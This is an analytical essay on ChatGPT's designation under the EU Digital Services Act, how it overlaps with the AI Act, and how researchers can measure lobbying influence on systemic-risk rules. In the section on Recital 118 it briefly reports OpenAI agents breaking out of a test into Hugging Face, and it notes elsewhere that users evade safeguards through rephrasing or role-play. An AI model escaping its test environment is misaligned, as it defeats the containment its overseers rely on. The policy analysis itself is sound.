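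The second risk gives OpenAI the most freedom under both laws. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine have sued the company in California, and Lorente and Gardhouse describe another US lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide. Harm of this kind usually develops over long conversations, and the designation may not cover that part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to consider public mental health when it looks for further systemic risks under the AI Act. The Next Web is therefore too categorical in concluding that a teenager's dependency on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under that Act either. OpenAI could still end its analysis by arguing that this dependency is not "specific" to advanced models, because children can also form such bonds with much simpler chatbots. The AI Office could reply that a more persuasive model with far more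 users makes the danger greater, but it would have to win that argument, which it does not need to make about cyberattacks.

The AI Act is much clearer than the DSA on cyberattacks. The DSA's risk category for illegal content covers its "dissemination", a word that doesn't easily describe code ChatGPT writes for one person in private. Lorente and Gardhouse argue, however, that producing illegal material on demand, tailored to the user's skill, is about as dangerous as spreading it. They note that users can still get round the safeguards by rephrasing a request or disguising it as a role-play. The DSA's public security category covers cyberattacks more easily, but Article 34 doesn't specify how much help to a hacker is too much, whereas OpenAI's framework under the Code must.

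### When one assessment counts for both

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to spare companies duplicate work when a model is part of a service designated under the DSA. The DSA's risk rules already apply to such models, so authorities presume that the company has met the "corresponding" AI Act duties unless someone identifies "significant systemic risks" in the model that the DSA does not cover.

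This presumption has limits for ChatGPT. Other companies pay OpenAI for access to its models and build their own products on them. The DSA assessment of ChatGPT doesn't cover those products, so the presumption shouldn't either. The word "corresponding" also excludes duties with no equivalent in the DSA, such as reporting serious incidents with a model to the AI Office. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

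The exception matters most for risks that involve no ChatGPT user. For example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face without anyone using a search engine. An excellent DSA assessment of ChatGPT could omit such an event, so OpenAI can hardly rely on it to show that it has dealt with loss of control. The exception matters least for false election information, because Article 34 lists elections and a good DSA assessment should cover most of the problem.

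Recital 118 does not specify who has to identify the uncovered risk. OpenAI could do it in its model report, the scientific panel could send an alert, or the AI Office could find the risk itself. Until one of them does, OpenAI benefits from the presumption.

This gives OpenAI a reason not to define the designated service too narrowly. If it argues that the chat function is outside the DSA, it avoids a DSA assessment of long conversations with distressed teenagers, but it can't then claim that such an assessment covers those conversations under the AI Act. This is only a modest deterrent in practice, since OpenAI can still argue under the AI Act that the risk is not specific to advanced models. Both laws could then fail to protect a child's safety, with OpenAI giving a different legal reason under each.

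### What OpenAI must do, and by when

The Commission's page gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports differ. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the end of December, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives the end of November, only three months after notification.

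By then OpenAI must assess its risks and adopt measures against them. It must also set up an independent compliance function, submit to yearly audits, publish an archive of its adverts and give researchers access to data. Slaughter and May report that OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, so its first assessment has to cover an advertising system with hardly any history.

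Slaughter and May expect AI companies to find it harder than older services to meet the duty to reassess risks before launches with a "critical impact", because AI products change quickly and there is little guidance. A new model can change how ChatGPT answers every question without changing the interface. Auditors avoided defining "critical impact" even for ordinary platforms, so OpenAI will probably set its own standard at first.

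No risk assessment of ChatGPT under the DSA was known to have been published by early December 2026, and none was due. The public may have to wait until 2028 to read one if OpenAI takes as long as the first platforms did.

No court challenge by OpenAI was known either. A company normally has two months and ten days to ask the General Court to annul a decision, so OpenAI's deadline probably passed in November, though a case filed at the last moment can take weeks to become public. The Next Web wrote that it would be awkward for OpenAI to dispute a designation based on its own figures. Disputing the category instead would also have been awkward because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024.

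### Numbers, arguments and discretion

OpenAI's user count determined when the Commission had to face the question. Scholars could debate the category without immediate consequence when the count was 41.3 million, but the Commission had to respond once it reached 120.4 million. The numbers mattered much less after that, since a further rise of nearly 40 million did not visibly speed up the decision. OpenAI's choice to count only search may have a longer effect, because it gives the company a ready-made description of the designated service. The Commission doesn't have to accept it. In Stripchat's case, the Commission replaced the company's count with its own, and the judges agreed.

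The scholars' influence is harder to establish. Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed the search engine category almost three years before the Commission adopted it, and their reasoning closely matches the result. But legislators put much the same idea into Recital 119 in 2024, and the Commission could have taken it from there. The two academic articles of 17 and 20 February 2026 came too late to have suggested the category, because the Commission source had already told Stieffatre that ChatGPT was "like a search engine". The most distinctively academic proposal, to assess custom GPTs as a platform, does not appear in the announcement.

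The Commission had little discretion over the threshold but a great deal over everything else. It took ten months, chose a category that avoided counting custom GPT users, and did not say in the announcement whether the chat function is a related system, though it could have. OpenAI will therefore be the first to decide that question, in an assessment that the public won't see for some time.

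## How relative influence can be assessed

It is hard to tell whether scholars' arguments affected how the Commission classified ChatGPT. Political scientists who study lobbying in Brussels have long struggled with such questions, and *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews their methods. Dür too treats influence as causal, so measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the actor, which nobody can observe.

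### Why the obvious measures mislead

Formal power shows who can decide, but the ideas in a decision may come from someone else. Power may also take years to have an effect, as in the case about TikTok's feed.

Some actors have influence without doing anything. Dür's example is EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. If officials avoid cases about civic discourse because a platform might sue, the platform has influenced enforcement in the same way.

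Presence in meetings is easier to count. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings MEPs held on the AI Act in 2023 and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures show unequal access, but a meeting may change nothing. Groups sometimes lobby mainly to satisfy their own members. An American project covering 98 issues also found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success.

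Whether an actor got what it wanted is also poor evidence of its influence, because a winner may have been lucky and a loser may have prevented something worse. If two sides lobby in opposite directions and the text stays the same, both may have had a lot of influence, a problem Dür calls "counteractive lobbying".

Timing can also hide influence. A law may pass with hardly any lobbying because companies shaped the proposal before it was published. Similarly, counting comments on the drafts of the Code of Practice would miss any influence that OpenAI's earlier list of risks had on the drafts.

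### Four methods

| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference attainment | Actors' positions and the outcome, on one scale | Measure how near the outcome lies to each position | A score for each actor | Mistaking luck for influence |
| Process tracing | Documents, dates, press reports, interviews | Reconstruct the steps from a demand to a decision | A causal account of one case | Mistaking missing records for missing influence |
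| Comparison of submissions with drafts | Submissions and each version of the text | Track demands or wording from one version to the next | Matches, or estimated positions | Assuming that a match proves a cause |
| Interviews and network analysis | Actors' opinions, or records of their contacts | Ask who mattered, or map who is connected to whom | A ranking by reputation, or a map of connections | Mistaking reputation or access for influence |

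#### Preference attainment

Early studies of this kind were small. Schneider and Baltz examined 15 Commission proposals in four countries, and Mahoney examined 26 issues. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, covered 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 positions, taken by 461 organisations, on lines from 0 to 100. They also marked the outcome and the "reversion point", where policy would have been without a new law. The formula is:

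success = |position − reversion point| − |position − outcome|

One of the issues was tyre noise. Manufacturers opposed stricter limits (position 0, also the reversion point), and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The final rules were at 75. The formula gives the manufacturers a score of |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75 and the environmental groups |100 − 0| − |100 − 75| = +75.

Across all issues, citizen groups scored 25.16 on average and businesses −1.82. Businesses were typically closer to the final outcome, but they had started close to the status quo and the new laws moved away from it. The researchers checked the officials' memories by comparing 251 of the positions with the groups' written consultation responses, and the two agreed closely.

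The study does not establish that business also loses disputes about systemic risk. Businesses scored 23.59 where the European Parliament was only consulted, and Parliament had no vote on the Code or on any DSA case. The study also begins when the Commission publishes a proposal. *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, a later paper by Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, acknowledges the objection that this starting point may miss business success at the agenda-setting stage.

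Another difficulty is the small number of cases. Luck and coding errors may cancel out across 112 issues, but the Commission has taken only two final decisions on systemic risk under the DSA.

#### Process tracing

With so few decisions, it makes sense to study each one closely. Dür's leading example of process tracing is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched the single market in the 1980s. Cowles showed that the Round Table had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in their decisions and that its activities coincided with the relaunch.

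The main strength of this method is that researchers who know a case well can test other explanations. But they rarely find evidence for every step, and the people they interview may forget or exaggerate. Researchers also have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. In one study, oil companies strongly opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and prevented it. The researcher still judged their influence to be minor because it concerned only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the companies got what they wanted. Dismissing technical questions in this way would be a serious mistake in a study of systemic risk, where a technical choice, such as how many similar videos count as too many, can decide the case.

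Corporate Europe Observatory did something close to process tracing for the Code. It used interviews and lobby papers, including one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", to establish what companies wanted and how they could reach the drafters. It did not establish what the drafters did with the requests, which process tracing would require.

Researchers can also look for known tactics. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that searched news articles about global AI events and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act in the interest of corporations. This list may be incomplete, because news articles cover only the lobbying that journalists notice.

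#### Comparing submissions with drafts

Heike Klüver made this method practical for large numbers of texts. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), Klüver compared the Commission's initial proposals and the final laws with interest groups' submissions to online consultations. The software used, Wordfish, estimates each text's position from the relative frequency of single words.

Comparing texts by word frequency is fast but can mislead. "Providers must assess discrimination" and "providers must not have to assess discrimination" use mostly the same words for opposite demands. *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* says that using Wordfish to attribute influence is controversial. Klüver (2015) replied to two critics that none of their objections prevents researchers from using text analysis successfully.

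The choice of method can change findings about influence. Klüver and Mahoney both concluded that the type of group makes no difference to lobbying success, whereas Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups were much more successful than business. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) likewise found that results depend on whether researchers account for a reversion point.

Copied wording is stronger evidence of influence than a similar position. While the EU was negotiating its data protection law, a website called LobbyPlag showed which amendments MEPs had copied from lobbyists. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), one MEP tabled more than 150 amendments to weaken the proposal, many of them copied. The copying proves only where the amendments came from, so assessing the lobbyists' influence would also require checking which ones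 Parliament adopted and why.

Researchers have begun to apply text analysis to the two laws. Loehr's student thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), used it to study how interest groups shaped the AI Act through the public consultation. The Commission's 2020 consultation on the DSA received 2,863 valid responses. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) analysed the answers about recommender systems, but to study opinions rather than influence. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier project that grouped 830 responses on the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act by topic.

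Bertaglia and colleagues built a tool that links every topic to an exact quotation. They tested it on 4,322 submissions about a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the original text. The tool makes it much easier to establish who asked for what. The next step in assessing influence is to look for the same demand in a later draft.

American research suggests caution about what counts as a match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, so the researchers doubt that companies dominate through public comments alone. The paper also cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without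 any change to the binding text. *DOCKET* (2026), by contrast, finds that agencies broadly take up commenters' wording. For the DSA and the Code, an acknowledgement of "stakeholder input" should therefore count as much weaker evidence of influence than a changed clause.

#### Interviews and network analysis

The simplest approach is to ask people who they think had influence. Dür's review calls the result "attributed influence". Well-informed people can take private contacts into account, but lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In a study of EU trade policy, NGOs complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. The two sides made similar complaints about the Code. Experts can be wrong too, particularly if they repeat the common belief that big companies always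 win.

Combining the actor's own view, other participants' views and the researcher's assessment based on process tracing can reduce these biases. If all three agree that an NGO changed a guideline, the claim has much stronger support than it would from the NGO's annual report alone.

Network analysis assesses influence from relationships rather than opinions. Researchers record who meets, funds, employs or cites whom, then calculate which actors have the most connections or link otherwise unconnected groups. In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin regards such relationships as a major source of power and recommends studying them. A network map could show, for example, that a consultancy works for both a regulator and the companies that regulator supervises, but not whether the consultancy changed anyone's mind.

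### A worked example

Suppose researchers rate each draft of the Code from 0 to 1 for how far it obliges providers to assess risks to people's rights. At 0 the assessment is entirely optional, and at 1 every provider must assess every such risk. In this invented example, the first draft scores 0.7 and the final text scores 0.3.

| | Preferred text | Distance from first draft | Distance from final text |
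|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| NGOs | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The text has moved 0.4 towards the firms and 0.4 away from the NGOs, so the firms have done better on a simple measure of preference attainment.

But suppose the Commission's lawyers had decided before any firm commented that the AI Act supported a text at 0.3. The final version would have been the same without the firms, so their influence would be zero. If the text would have been at 0.6 without them, they caused 0.3 of the 0.4 shift. The table would be identical in both cases because it records only what happened, not what would have happened without the firms.

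The NGOs may also have had more influence than the table suggests. If a third draft had been at 0.1 and the NGOs had persuaded the drafters to raise it to 0.3, the NGOs' distance from the text would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 in the last round, even though it rose over the whole process. Comparing only the first and last versions would hide this.

The starting point matters just as much. With the first draft as the starting point, the formula used by Dür and colleagues gives the firms +0.4 and the NGOs −0.4. But if the starting point is what would have happened without agreement on a code, and that would have left rights risks at 0, the firms score |0.1 − 0| − |0.1 − 0.3| = −0.1 and the NGOs score |1 − 0| − |1 − 0.3| = +0.3, which makes the NGOs the winners. A starting point of 0 is probably too low, since Article 55 of the AI Act would have applied even without a code. But nobody knows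 how strictly the AI Office would have interpreted it, and the NGOs win with any starting point below 0.3.

Finally, the firms may have asked for 0.1 as a bargaining position, hoping to get 0.3. The final text would then be exactly what they wanted.

Dated documents might resolve these doubts, which better arithmetic can't. An internal note proposing 0.3 before the firms sent their comments would suggest that the Commission already wanted the change. A later note giving a firm's argument as the reason for the change would suggest that the firm influenced it. Dür recommends combining methods because preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it. But no formula determines which method is right when they disagree.

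### Power and expertise

These methods can help establish whether an actor had influence. Josephine Adekola tries to explain why some actors have more influence than others when people disagree about a risk. *Light me up* (Adekola, Fischbacher-Smith and Fischbacher-Smith, 2019) describes four factors that make a view of a risk more or less prominent in policy: power, expertise, communication and trust. Griffin applies the first two to the DSA.

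Power here includes the right to decide and the ability to set the agenda, control information, maintain close relations with policymakers and resist the dominant view. Expertise depends on both what people know and whether others recognise their knowledge. Policymakers usually trust technical experts more than people who have experienced a harm.

Power and recognised expertise reinforce each other. Powerful institutions help decide whose knowledge counts, and recognised experts gain access to those institutions. A platform has both, whereas the Commission had the power to investigate TikTok's feed before it had the expertise to test it. Independent researchers have expertise but lack the power to act on it. A job applicant whom a biased model marks down knows the harm at first hand, but may have no power, and officials may not recognise that knowledge as expertise.

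Adekola and colleagues tested their framework on the British debate about e-cigarettes. In 2014, 53 specialists urged the World Health Organization not to regulate e-cigarettes like tobacco, and 129 other experts replied by calling for new controls. Both sides had experts, so expertise alone could not settle the matter. In 2015, an expert review for Public Health England, a government agency, concluded that e-cigarettes were about 95% less harmful than smoking. Soon afterwards the government decided that doctors could prescribe them.

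Adekola and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts' close relationship with policymakers. That is plausible, but they infer it largely from the order of events, and the government may have wanted the policy anyway. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for measuring it.

### A grid for systemic risk

Most research on EU lobbying deals with laws, which have a final text. The meaning of systemic risk has none and keeps changing. A risk may also be prominent in official documents while the product that causes it stays the same. It therefore makes sense to assess one risk at a time, scoring each actor on four questions:

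| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the risk first? | The actor adopted it from others | The actor gave a known risk a new name or scope | The actor named it first, and others followed |
| Whose data and wording did the decisive text use? | None of the actor's | Some, or only as background | The actor's data or wording supports the main conclusion |
| Who could block the result? | The actor had no means | The actor could delay it or make it costly | The actor could stop it |
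| Did company conduct follow the actor's view? | No | On paper only | In the product or in daily practice |

The first two questions mainly concern agenda-setting and expertise, and the third concerns power. The fourth tests whether any of this mattered to users. A high score is only a reason to suspect influence, so for each one the researcher should also record what would probably have happened without the actor and how strong the evidence for that is.

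TikTok's "rabbit holes" can serve as a trial. The scores below are rough judgments on the position in early December 2026:

| Question | TikTok | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk | 1 | 2 |
| Supplied data and wording | 1 | 2 |
| Could block the result | 1 | 2 |
| Conduct followed its view | 2 | 0 |

The Commission was publicly investigating the effect in February 2024, before TikTok gave it its own category in the 2025 assessment. If outside researchers described it even earlier, the Commission's first score should fall. The Commission based its preliminary findings on its own analysis of videos, but also on TikTok's internal documents. The Commission can close the case or find a breach, and TikTok can contest a decision in court.

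The individual rows are more informative than the totals, which are almost equal at 5 for TikTok and 6 for the Commission. The Commission has largely taken over the official description of the risk, but TikTok still decides how the feed works, and no change to the feed in response to the findings was publicly known. If TikTok stops ranking videos by viewing time after a final decision, the scores in the last row will reverse.

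Two people should score each case separately and then compare their results. Dür and colleagues did this when they checked positions against consultation papers, and a third person settled disagreements. Comparing scores would show where value judgments affect the results, though it would not remove those judgments.

### Which records researchers can use

The grid depends on dated records, and many of the most useful ones are confidential:

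| Subject | Public | Confidential or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' risk assessments | Edited reports and audits, after a delay | Full versions and internal tests |
| Requests for information under the DSA | Press releases naming the subject | The requests themselves |
| DSA investigations | Announcements and a redacted copy of the decision against X | Case files, testing methods and most reasons for not acting |
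| The Board's yearly report | The report | The source of most individual statements |
| The Code of Practice | All drafts, the final text and the signatories | Minutes of the provider workshops and the effect of individual comments |
| Model providers' risk management | Policies that providers choose to publish | Full model reports sent to the AI Office |
| Incidents involving AI models | What companies, victims or researchers disclose | Reports filed with the AI Office |
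| Lobbying on the laws | Consultation responses and lobby registers | Many private conversations and letters |

Researchers can sometimes get past these limits. Griffin suggests seeking the Commission's internal documents through freedom of information requests, interviewing current and former platform employees, and attending industry events. Lawsuits and leaks have also produced valuable material, but they are unpredictable and reveal much more about some companies than others.

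Public documents can disappear, so a researcher who wants to know whether a regulator changed a company's policy should save each version as it appears. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected successive versions of the policies that twelve AI developers had published on catastrophic risks. Fourteen of the 50 files came from the Internet Archive, and three known versions could not be recovered. Anthropic lists the changes between four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the list. The text of a policy alone is not evidence that the company follows it.

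Gaps in the record also distort comparisons between actors. NGOs usually publish their demands, so researchers can easily look for them in later texts, but a company that persuades an official in private leaves much less evidence. The most successful lobbying may stop a case before it begins, leaving no decision to study. Dür notes the same bias in research based on the Commission's database of proposals, which omits initiatives that lobbyists blocked early.

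The Commission's press releases on DSA enforcement provide some of the evidence needed to assess influence. According to Griffin, by April 2025 the Commission had sent 66 requests for information to 23 services but opened only 10 formal proceedings. Researchers could follow each subject from the first request to see whether it led to formal proceedings, a change by the company or nothing. Where nothing followed, they would need the Commission's internal documents to learn whether the company had given a good answer, officials had other priorities or someone had persuaded officials to drop the matter.
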